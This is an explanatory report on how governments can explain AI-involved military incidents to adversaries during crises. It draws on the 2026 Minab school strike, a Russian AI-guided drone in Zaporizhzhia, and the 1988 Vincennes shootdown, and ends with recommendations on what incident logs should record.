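# Explaining an AI-Involved Military Incident to an Adversary During a Crisis

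## What has to be explained after an AI-involved incident, and to whom?

An AI-involved incident is a harmful or alarming military event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system chose, recommended or carried out part of the action. Examples include a drone attacking the wrong ship and an air strike on a fuel depot that targeting software had wrongly listed as a missile store. If the system's owner did not intend the harm, it can make an accident claim, a statement that its forces caused the harm unintentionally. In a crisis, the owner may have only hours to make that claim believable, because the harmed state's leaders are deciding whether to strike back.

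Militaries are expanding their use of autonomous systems. At the end of September 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together American drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Planning for failures is newer. In *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, Kahn (2023) warned that there were no established protocols for when an AI-enabled weapon goes wrong, which she assumed would eventually happen.

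### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense used nearly those words in a 2012 directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The revised version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

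A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions for people to approve. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch how one might work. Analysts ask for targets in an area, and the software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already in position, and the software proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of the harm. A commander and a military lawyer weigh the result. US forces now use such systems in operations, most recently in Iran, but the directive on autonomy does not cover them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this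 gap to a presumption that the software leaves human judgment intact. They think the presumption is wrong because the software narrows the options before any person sees them.

The difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system matters a good deal to an accident claim. When an autonomous weapon fails, its owner can say that no person decided on that shot. When a decision-support system fails, a person did decide, and the owner has to argue that this person relied on a bad recommendation, which may sound to a rival very much like an order.

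Many real systems fall between full human control and full autonomy. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, though Russia's V2U has come closest. Automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, but a typical strike by a single small attack drone still takes three to six people. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) adds that a loitering munition, a drone that finds a target and crashes into it, may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes during its service. For the next few years, then, most incidents will probably involve a person at some stage, and the dispute afterwards will be about how much that person did.

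The terms used in an explanation can themselves be misunderstood. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in unofficial US-Chinese talks on military AI, recalled in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) that the two sides meant different things by lethal autonomous weapons and were "talking past each other" until both wrote down their definitions. The teams went on to write parallel glossaries, of which Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American one. Experts misunderstood each other even without the pressure of a crisis, so a government that announces during one that its "autonomous system" malfunctioned cannot assume that the other government will understand what it meant.

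What anyone can explain also depends on whether the software follows written rules or contains a trained neural network. In a rule-based weapon, engineers have written down the conditions for attack. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s, seeks out radar emissions, and if it hits the wrong thing, an investigator can read the rule and see which condition the target met. A neural network has no such rule. It takes in the pixels of a camera image as numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers by stored values called weights, adds up the results and transforms them. The last layer produces scores, such as 0.93 for "warship" and 0.04 for "fishing boat". A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights. Engineers run many labelled examples through the network, and the program repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring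 the scores closer to the labels. The network's makers have to find out afterwards which features of an image drive its scores.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe neural networks as brittle because their performance can fall sharply in conditions missing from the training data, even when a person would think the differences irrelevant. They give the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Performance can also drift after deployment, and operators may not notice because they cannot fully audit how the model produces its outputs.

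### A hypothetical case and the four questions

In a hypothetical case, two states are in a standoff over a naval blockade. One state's uncrewed patrol boat fires on the other's coast guard cutter and kills four people. The state that owns the boat did not order it to fire.

The hardware is realistic. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list an American fleet of uncrewed surface vessels as deployed and a Chinese uncrewed patrol ship as demonstrated. They also describe a plausible cause of this sort of failure. An AI-powered weapon patrolling a border could misclassify warning shots as an attack and return fire.

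The rival will want to know what happened, whether it was ordered, why the system acted as it did, and whether it will happen again. Each question calls for its own evidence, so it would be a mistake for the owner to answer all four with a single sentence about a software fault.

Sensor and weapon data, including the boat's position and heading, its radar and camera recordings, and the time of each shot, help establish what happened. Much of this should be in the incident log, the time-stamped record of a system's inputs, outputs, software version and human commands. The rival also has evidence, such as the cutter's radar data and survivors' testimony, so each side can check the other's account. But agreeing on what happened does not settle whether the owner intended it. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper by Sisson that grew out of the same unofficial talks, points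 out that states observe both technical failures and deliberate uses as actions by a military platform, so a malfunction would look the same as an attack to the cutter's crew.

To show that nobody ordered the shot, the owner needs command records, including the patrol's orders, the limits on its use of force, the boat's operating mode and its messages to and from shore. But the owner keeps these records itself, and a suspicious rival can always suppose that the real order was sent another way. Even if the capital gave no order, the AI may not be the cause. The 2012 directive's list of possible causes, as FAS quotes it, includes human error, lost communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attack. Sisson also allows for unauthorised use. If a local commander had switched the boat to automatic fire against instructions, the government could truthfully say that it ordered no attack, but it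 would then have to explain why it could not control its own navy.

Explaining why the system acted as it did requires examining the model. Engineers can run the same software on the recorded inputs or use interpretability, the study of which computations inside a neural network produce its outputs. Sisson distinguishes model errors that investigators can identify from those they cannot. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant who comments on the paper, counts flawed data and disconnected sensors among the comprehensible errors, which the system's owner can offer as an explanation. If the engineers find no such error, they can report only that the network scored the cutter as hostile, which restates the event without explaining it.

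Showing that an incident will not happen again requires proof of a remedy, which the weapon's owner can sometimes provide without knowing the cause. Ordering every boat of that type back to port, for example, prevents a repeat for now. It is harder to show that the boats are safe to send out again. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that attempts to make AI more robust tend to fix one problem while potentially worsening another. Someone must also decide what error rate is acceptable. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop that when this came up in the unofficial talks, a Chinese official proposed a 75% safety level, to the Americans' disbelief, though it may have been a joke. The same former official doubted that either country would let the other lead an investigation into its forces, and asked how a rival could then trust that the owner had found the cause and would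 keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the problem.

### Who has to be persuaded, and how fast

The rival's leaders are the first audience because they decide whether to retaliate. They probably care most about whether anyone ordered the boat's actions. Their military has a more urgent concern, because other boats of the same type may still be at sea and the captain of the next cutter to meet one needs to know whether to fire first. Officers and their engineers are also best placed to find flaws in a technical explanation.

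The explanation also has to work for the public in both countries. The rival's citizens know that four people died, and leaders who accept the claim that it was an accident must defend that choice at home. The owner's citizens read the same statement and may take it as an admission that the navy has lost control of a weapon. Allies have a stake because they may run similar software, or may have to fight if the crisis spreads. No single text serves all of these readers well. Camera footage and classification scores might satisfy a rival admiral, but they will mean little to the public and might also help the admiral's forces defeat the boat.

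Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. The harmed state sees the action and the effect but not the initiation, where the fault lies. It then chooses among limiting the damage, engaging the force it blames, and retaliating. An explanation has to arrive before that choice is settled. Analyzing the model may take far longer, while the deaths are known within the hour. If the responding side also uses AI-enabled weapons, a second failure could follow the first.

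A crisis also changes what people are ready to believe. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm because, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles and the system was new and relatively untested. Petrov could dismiss the alert because it did not look like the attack that people feared. The patrol boat's owner will find it harder to convince the adversary that the shots were unintended, because a few shots at one cutter in the middle of a blockade look just like a deliberate probe.

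Participants in the unofficial US-Chinese talks role-played a similar case involving two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's weapon hit an aircraft and killed the other's pilot, and the players had to show that the algorithm was at fault and that nobody had intended it. According to the former official, they soon saw that in such a tense relationship "nobody's going to believe either side". The official thought a state could prove such an accident only if a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency had already been done. This is one anonymous recollection of a tabletop exercise, and a cabinet dealing with real casualties might react differently from the experts. Still, the participants had met to build understanding between the United States and China, and the accident claim failed even among them.

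### The problem as Meserole, Fujimoto and Benz state it

Chris Meserole helped to start those talks while at the Brookings Institution. At a later Brookings panel, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Meserole described the original fear that two powers with very little trust and no channel on the subject could misread each other and end up in a conflict that neither wanted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports an earlier point Meserole made about accidents, in a 2023 conversation with P. Dean and H. Toner on AI in nuclear command. If a military AI system caused an accident and the other side took it for aggression, Meserole held, de-escalation would be exceedingly difficult. Meserole also argued that diplomatic channels are essential because they foster cooperation even where trust is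 low.

Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, write that states have traditionally settled misunderstandings by exchanging evidence until they agree on an explanation. They argue that AI undermines this process because models fail in unpredictable ways that are hard to explain simply or fix reliably. A state that can neither convincingly explain a lethal failure nor guarantee against another loses its rival's trust. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that governments should set up communication protocols suited to AI before they deploy autonomous weapons.

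The position paper offers no case in which a crisis worsened because nobody could explain a model. It also describes older diplomacy rather generously, since a missile with no neural network can leave a rival just as unsure whether someone gave the order. The paper's argument applies most directly to why the system acted as it did and whether it will do so again. The system's owner can use radar tracks and message logs to address what happened and whether anyone ordered it, without examining the model's internals.

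If the rival finds the command records credible on their own, the patrol boat's owner can leave the network's behavior unexplained for months while engineers investigate. If the rival suspects the records are incomplete, the owner will have to use the malfunction to prove that there was no order, and the malfunction is the hardest part of the account to demonstrate.

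## How were two AI-involved strikes of 2026 explained?

Two strikes in 2026 left enough of a public record to compare with the patrol boat case. On 28 February a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. On 6 July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine, apparently while its onboard software was choosing the target. The first case involved a decision-support system and the second something close to an autonomous weapon.

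Both strikes happened during open war, so neither Tehran nor Kyiv had to decide whether the strike was the start of one. The two cases show how governments and investigators put together an explanation, but not how a crisis short of war would go.

### How the school became a target

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force. According to a July reconstruction by the news agency AP (2026), the building had once belonged to the base, but the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago. The change was visible in satellite images. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and finds a play area on Google Earth by 2017.

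American target records still described a military site. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with intelligence on foreign forces, labelled the building as a target and passed the label to Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, according to New York Times reporting cited by Gizmodo. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but flagged it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Reviewers looked at the building several more times, but nobody updated the entry. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

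The repeated reviews may have made matters worse. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target and asked what formal procedure analysts have for raising such concerns (Kaine, 2026). A reviewer who starts from the same old entry and pictures updates the date on the file without adding evidence, and the next reader may find the new date reassuring.

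Other safeguards failed too. The Pentagon keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and mosques, but Wes Bryant, who worked in its civilian protection office, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date and that Hegseth's cuts to the office stopped them from updating it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, relaying CNN, says the platform that staff use to develop targets also displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Analysts can also check the intelligence behind a target in an optional step called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable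 to skip that step on the first day of a campaign, The Decoder reports, but it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it.

The software at issue was the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system of the kind Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to Project Maven, a Pentagon program founded in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. Palantir now produces it. In Iran, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Planners then build a strike by clicking and dragging on a screen, which takes minutes instead of hours or days. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is one part of the system, according to Defense One (2026).

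The scale was new. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. But this rate does not show how long anyone spent on the school because, according to Kaine's letter, the school was on lists that the military had drawn up beforehand.

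Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, acknowledged the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets but insisted that humans approved the strike, according to *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* from the news aggregator Particle.news. To call the Minab strike an accident, the United States would therefore have to claim that commanders ordered it believing the school was something else, much as it blamed faulty target data after bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

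### How much of it was the AI?

Named officials, including Cooper, have publicly confirmed that the campaign used AI. At a Palantir conference in March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's work in Iran. The public evidence about AI's role in targeting the school is much weaker and comes almost entirely from anonymous officials. The Pentagon has not released anything that shows whether Maven proposed the building, ranked it, or merely displayed a target that someone had already chosen.

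The anonymous accounts also changed over time. In March, officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error was more probable. Semafor, citing its own sources, ran a headline with the same message, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave Bloomberg a longer list of causes. A partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), relays the list as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI. Its headline mentions only AI, but its text describes AI as one contributing cause among several. The Ukrainian outlet Focus also names Maven in its summary of the Bloomberg report, *Провал разведки и технологий* ("Failure of Intelligence and Technology")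 (Калинин, 2026).

These accounts are probably compatible. People mislabelled the building and failed to correct the label years before anyone connected Claude to Maven. Overreliance on AI would have contributed later, if staff accepted the target because it appeared on the screen in finished form, without checking the underlying images. If Maven took the building's classification from the official database, it would have shown a naval facility and no sign of a school, while working as designed. An ordinary human check would not have caught the error either because, as Semafor notes, reviewers who had the outdated information and did not compare old and new images had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

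Blaming a stale database protects the AI program, while blaming the software shifts some of the blame away from the commanders who proceeded despite the warnings. Without a record of what Maven displayed and how the approving officer responded, an outsider cannot tell how much these interests have shaped the explanations.

### What officials knew and what they said

The United States learned quite quickly that it was responsible. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reports that officials knew within hours. PressTV is Iranian state television, but it attributes this to officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation. A US official told AP, slightly more cautiously, that the military knew from the first news reports that it had carried out strikes nearby, but needed time to verify Iran's claim that a school was among the buildings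 hit. Cohen reports that within a week analysts had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the routine check on whether a weapon hit and damaged its intended target. Their results indicated that the United States had struck the school.

On 7 March, a week after the strike, President Donald Trump told reporters that it was "done by Iran", as ProPublica records, while Hegseth stood alongside and said that the matter was under investigation. The next day Bellingcat, an open-source investigations group, said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. Iranian state media later showed fragments of a Tomahawk at the site. The United States is the only party to the war known to have had Tomahawks, so evidence from outside American records contradicted the president's account within about a day.

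On 10 March Hegseth alleged at a briefing that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. This did not fit well with the president's statement, since it offered a justification for hitting a school rather than a denial of having hit one. The preliminary findings then leaked, and two US officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that military investigators had found the United States responsible. An unnamed official told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), that the military had opened a formal investigation that would take months and include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike.

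By 11 March the press had reported what amounted to an admission, but no official would be named as making it. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April, but Central Command withheld it. In late June Trump said, "I don't think it was us," and Hegseth promised the report "when the appropriate time is right", according to AP. In July Trump said in a Fox News interview that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but he doubted that any report could be conclusive. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated".

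Central Command also omitted the third stage that usually follows the first two in a damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to give a fuller account of the strike. As of early July nobody had ordered this stage, and Cohen's sources called its absence unprecedented for a strike this prominent. One source linked the omission to events a year earlier, when a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites and the agency's director afterwards lost the job. A US official said instead that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but the source said they could have. The official's reason might be sincere, but it does not explain why Central Command also restricted the interview material to a handful of officers.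 Cohen's sources thought that commanders still bombing Iran could have used that material to avoid further mistakes.

Members of Congress pressed for the findings without success. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported for Reuters that lawmakers demanded their release on 13 July. About two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. In a separate letter, Kaine set a deadline of 14 August for answers, including the names of everyone who still had to sign off.

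Meanwhile, in mid-September, a UN fact-finding mission of independent experts reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at a sports complex in the town of Lamerd. The experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and ruled out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the base. The State Department said the findings had no credibility, and the White House denounced the Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission. The same report also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), so it is hard to dismiss as biased towards Tehran.

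The mission's finding about the point of impact doesn't prove intent. It fits the database account equally well, because a missile lands in the same place whether planners believe the target is a naval facility or a school. Only evidence of what the planners believed can show which explanation is right, and the United States holds nearly all of that evidence.

In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's reporting that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the Minab school report before the 3 November elections, although it had been nearly finished for months. A month after the vote, there is no sign that the Pentagon has published it.

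AP contrasts this with the Kabul strike of August 2021, when an American missile killed ten civilians and the Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. The comparison is a bit unfair because the failures behind Minab went back years and involved several agencies, which is the reason a US official gave CNN for the delay. But that justifies only the delay in explaining why the strike happened. In the second week of March, the United States could have said that its missile had hit the school and that it did not yet know why, and its own analysts would have supported that statement.

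### The number of dead

During this silence, Iran publicized its state media's death toll of 168. Its footballers arrived at the World Cup wearing pins that read "#168", and its delegation to the talks on pausing the war called itself "Minab 168". But the Iranian authorities also made the strike harder to investigate by shutting down the internet on the first day of the war and keeping most foreign journalists out of the country. Families of the dead feared punishment for speaking, and for months the public had no list of names. Researchers had to work out from abroad how many people had died, and the published counts still differ.

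| Source of the count | Dead | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors on the first evening, via a resident who spoke to AP | at least 108 | Bodies at the hospital, which doctors thought an undercount |
| Michigan Public, March | at least 165 | Civilians, many of them children |
| The Intercept, March | at least 175 | Most of them children |
| Iranian state media, as AP cites them | 168 | All the dead, most of them children |
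| Iranian state media, as Cohen cites them | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Airwars, a London research group, via AP | 157 to 168 | 157 people identified by name: 123 children and 34 adults |
| UN fact-finding mission | at least 156 | Mostly children |

The UN figure comes from YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026), and it agrees with AP's total of at least 178 dead for Minab and Lamerd together, including 22 at Lamerd. Airwars' count is the best documented, because it spent months matching names to open sources. The count also suggests that 168 was the toll for everyone rather than for children alone, since Airwars could identify only 123 children and puts its upper limit for all the dead at 168. An American statement that got the number of dead children wrong by forty, in either direction, would have given Iran an easy reason to reject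 the rest.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

In Zaporizhzhia, the explanation came from the side that was attacked. The weapon was a Molniya, a small Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drone was heading for a gas station when it crashed into a wall and exploded. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* identifies the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48.

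Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times report, gives Ukrainian investigators' reasons for calling the drone autonomous. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They contained Jetson Orin modules, minicomputers that the American chipmaker Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the module from the attack was not encrypted, so experts could open the files.

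The missing antenna alone would not have shown that the drone used AI, because pilots steer some drones through a fiber-optic cable and others fly to coordinates entered before launch. The experts reported finding stronger evidence in the computer's memory. It held images of the terrain, which the drone could match against its camera view to stay on course, and code that they said showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to recognize and attack, including propane tanks. They inferred that operators had sent the drone to a particular gas station, where it was to pick out its exact target, most likely the tanks.

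By that account, people still made the larger choice, which is consistent with what CSIS found about drone autonomy in general. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the weapon "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". His description is more modest than the headlines and probably better. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians.

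Outsiders can check only part of this account. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones that had failed to explode and photographed the module in each, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that these were Jetson Orins. This confirms the hardware in drones of the same type. But Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article, and the public has only the word of Ukrainian officials for what its memory contained. Those officials have an obvious interest in the story. They also had experience with such drones, because Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July and says that Russia has been testing them in the city since May.

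Even a complete set of files would leave gaps. Code for recognizing propane tanks does not prove that the drone recognized one on its final approach, and a drone that hits a wall may have misread the scene, drifted off course or been damaged on the way. The files also don't identify who approved the attack. But they do offer evidence of intent, which the missile fragments at Minab could not. If the Ukrainian reading of the code is right, someone trained the drone to look for propane tanks and someone sent it to a gas station. Local air defense officials say that Russia has been aiming its test drones at gas station pumps and tanks as well as at military recruitment centers. Russia could hardly have blamed a software error for the choice of a civilian site.

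Meduza reports no Russian comment on the attack, and Russia does not seem to have tried to explain it since. The Ukrainian account became public without Moscow's cooperation in the second half of August, about seven weeks after the attack.

### Who could examine what

Much of the difference between the two cases comes from where the evidence was. At Minab, the mistake lay in a database entry, a note that commanders never saw, and the decisions of officers who proceeded despite a warning. None of that was on board the missile, so Iran could collect every fragment and prove whose weapon it was, but still not learn why anyone had chosen the building. In Zaporizhzhia, the weapon carried part of the targeting decision on board, and the people it attacked could recover and read that part.

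If this holds more generally, a government whose decision-support system fails will control nearly all the evidence about the failure, and its rival will have to take its word or wait for leaks. But when a government loses an autonomous weapon over enemy territory, the enemy's engineers may know more about the software than the government's own spokesman does, which would make a false statement about a malfunction risky. The enemy's access to that evidence depends on luck, though. The Ukrainians needed duds that had survived the landing and an unencrypted module, and the Russians can fix the encryption at any time.

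Although the patrol boat from the blockade is an autonomous weapon, it would probably leave its victims in Iran's position. It would fire and sail home with its computers, leaving the coast guard with a damaged cutter, some shell fragments and a radar recording. Its owner would hold the records, as the United States did after Minab, and would be similarly tempted to deny first and publish late. The United States could delay its answer for nine months partly because it was already at war with Iran, but the patrol boat's owner would not have that long.

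## What can recorded data show about a machine-assisted decision?

The patrol boat's owner would begin with whatever the boat had recorded. Such recordings can reveal errors in a crew's report, as they did in a case from 1988, long before neural networks were used in weapons. On 3 July that year, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had reported a fighter diving at the ship, but the ship's computers had recorded an airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian code.

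### The Vincennes tapes

The cruiser's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar, displayed them and guided missiles to them. It could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so the crew had to work that out from height, speed and radio signals. They did this during a gun battle with Iranian speedboats, while the ship's hard turns threw books and loose equipment off the desks. The Airbus had taken off late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, and was in the air for only seven minutes. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after first hearing of a possible threat.

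Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry reported in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with magnetic tapes from the ship's radar, command and weapons computers. The testimony and the tapes disagreed on the most important points. Meanwhile, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had given the public an account much like the crew's. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared his account with Fogarty's findings.

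| | The ship's own report, 3 July | Crowe's first public account | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | Climbing throughout, 13,500 feet at impact |
| Speed | 445 knots (about 510 mph) | More than 500 mph | 383 knots (about 440 mph) at impact |
| Identification signal | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used | "Electronic indications" of an F-14 | Only the civilian code 6760 |

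The ship sent that report more than nine hours after the shootdown. By then the regional command knew that an Iranian airliner was overdue at Dubai.

The tapes also helped explain the errors. Aircraft carry transponders, which reply to a radio query with a code, and an operator on the Vincennes had picked up a military code. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the code came from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas and that the operator attributed it to the airliner taking off. According to Fogarty, the operator had kept the query aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A sailor then looked for the flight in the published schedule and missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Dubai was in another time zone.

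Another crew member remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet when the aircraft was six miles away. The tapes show that it passed through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. He had probably remembered a real number but thought he saw it before the missile hit. An honest witness can make this mistake, and a government that relies on witnesses in the first hours will repeat it in good faith.

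The radio recordings may have supported the claim of an accident better than the radar data did. In the three minutes before firing, the American ship called the aircraft an "Iranian fighter" and then an "Iranian F-14" on a military distress frequency. A crew that knew it was about to shoot at an airliner had little reason to call it a fighter. The British frigate HMS Beaver supplied its own recordings of the warnings on the civilian frequency, so the Americans did not hold the only copy. Those recordings confirmed what the American ship had transmitted, but nobody could tell whether the pilots had heard it.

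The recorded data had gaps. Investigators could reconstruct the button presses of many operators, including one who asked more than twenty times for permission to point a guidance radar while the officer responsible kept pressing the wrong keys. But they could not extract any data from the display system that Rogers and his two senior officers used, so they did not know what those three had called up on their screens. The ship taped its radio circuits, but Fogarty's list of taped circuits does not include the internal net that carried the false altitude reports. Fogarty could only suggest that a petty officer had misread his console, or had read out ranges that others took for altitudes. A psychiatrist and a physiologist offered the explanation of "scenario fulfillment", in which a man convinced he faced an attack had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

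A courier took the tapes off the ship on 5 July, and the navy's laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, received them the next day. It sent its first results on 8 July, five days after the shootdown, and they showed the climb and the civilian code. Transport took up much of that time. A ship could now transmit the same few columns of numbers in minutes, so a first answer within hours is plausible if someone has arranged it beforehand.

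The public correction took much longer. The Pentagon had at first said that the airliner was as much as five miles outside its flight corridor. On 7 July its spokesman, Dan Howard, said only that it was at least 4.5 miles off the centre line and conceded "some confusion" about the corridor's width, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster*. Fogarty put it 3.37 nautical miles off centre, in a corridor that extended ten miles to either side. He held hearings from 13 to 19 July and submitted his report on 28 July, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved it on 19 August. The department admitted the mistake in full only then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, though for six weeks it had held data that contradicted the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

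The tapes did not settle who was to blame. Crowe accepted the recorded altitude but still wrote that Iran's actions were the "proximate cause", because Iranian boats had started the fight and Iran had let an airliner fly into it. Fogarty's report also helped Iran's argument by finding that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the engagement, although the crew's recorded warnings described the ship as operating in international waters.

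Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in May 1989. The two governments settled on 9 February 1996, before the court had ruled, and the court closed the case on 22 February (International Court of Justice, 1996). In the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States expressed "deep regret" without accepting fault, and both sides agreed that the text would set no legal precedent. The agreement provided $61.8 million for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, about $249,000 per death. This was part of a $131.8 million package. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996) shows that the other $70 million resolved unrelated financial disputes.

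### What an AI system would have to record

Aegis was in some ways easy to investigate. In an April 2026 report, ARI, an American AI policy group, points out that Aegis, unlike a trained model, ran on fixed if-then rules that engineers could trace afterwards. But the worst failure on the Vincennes was a petty officer's mental error, which no tape could record. When a neural network makes the same sort of judgment, the system can at least store every score it computes.

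A useful incident log starts with raw sensor data, such as camera frames and radar returns. Without them, an investigator can see how the software interpreted the scene but can't tell whether a person would have read it differently. The log also has to identify the exact version of the model and its configuration, including the list of permitted targets, the geographic limits and the thresholds. Two boats with identical networks can behave differently if one fires at a score of 0.90 and the other at 0.99. The log should also keep the scores for every category, not just the winning label, because scores of 0.93 for "attack" and 0.05 for "warning shots" suggest a different fault from scores of 0.51 and 0.47.

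The log should also record human commands, what the person saw when giving them, which warnings appeared on the screen and how long the person looked at it. This matters most for decision-support systems such as Maven. Communications records should cover the state of the link as well as the messages, to show whether an order could have reached the weapon.

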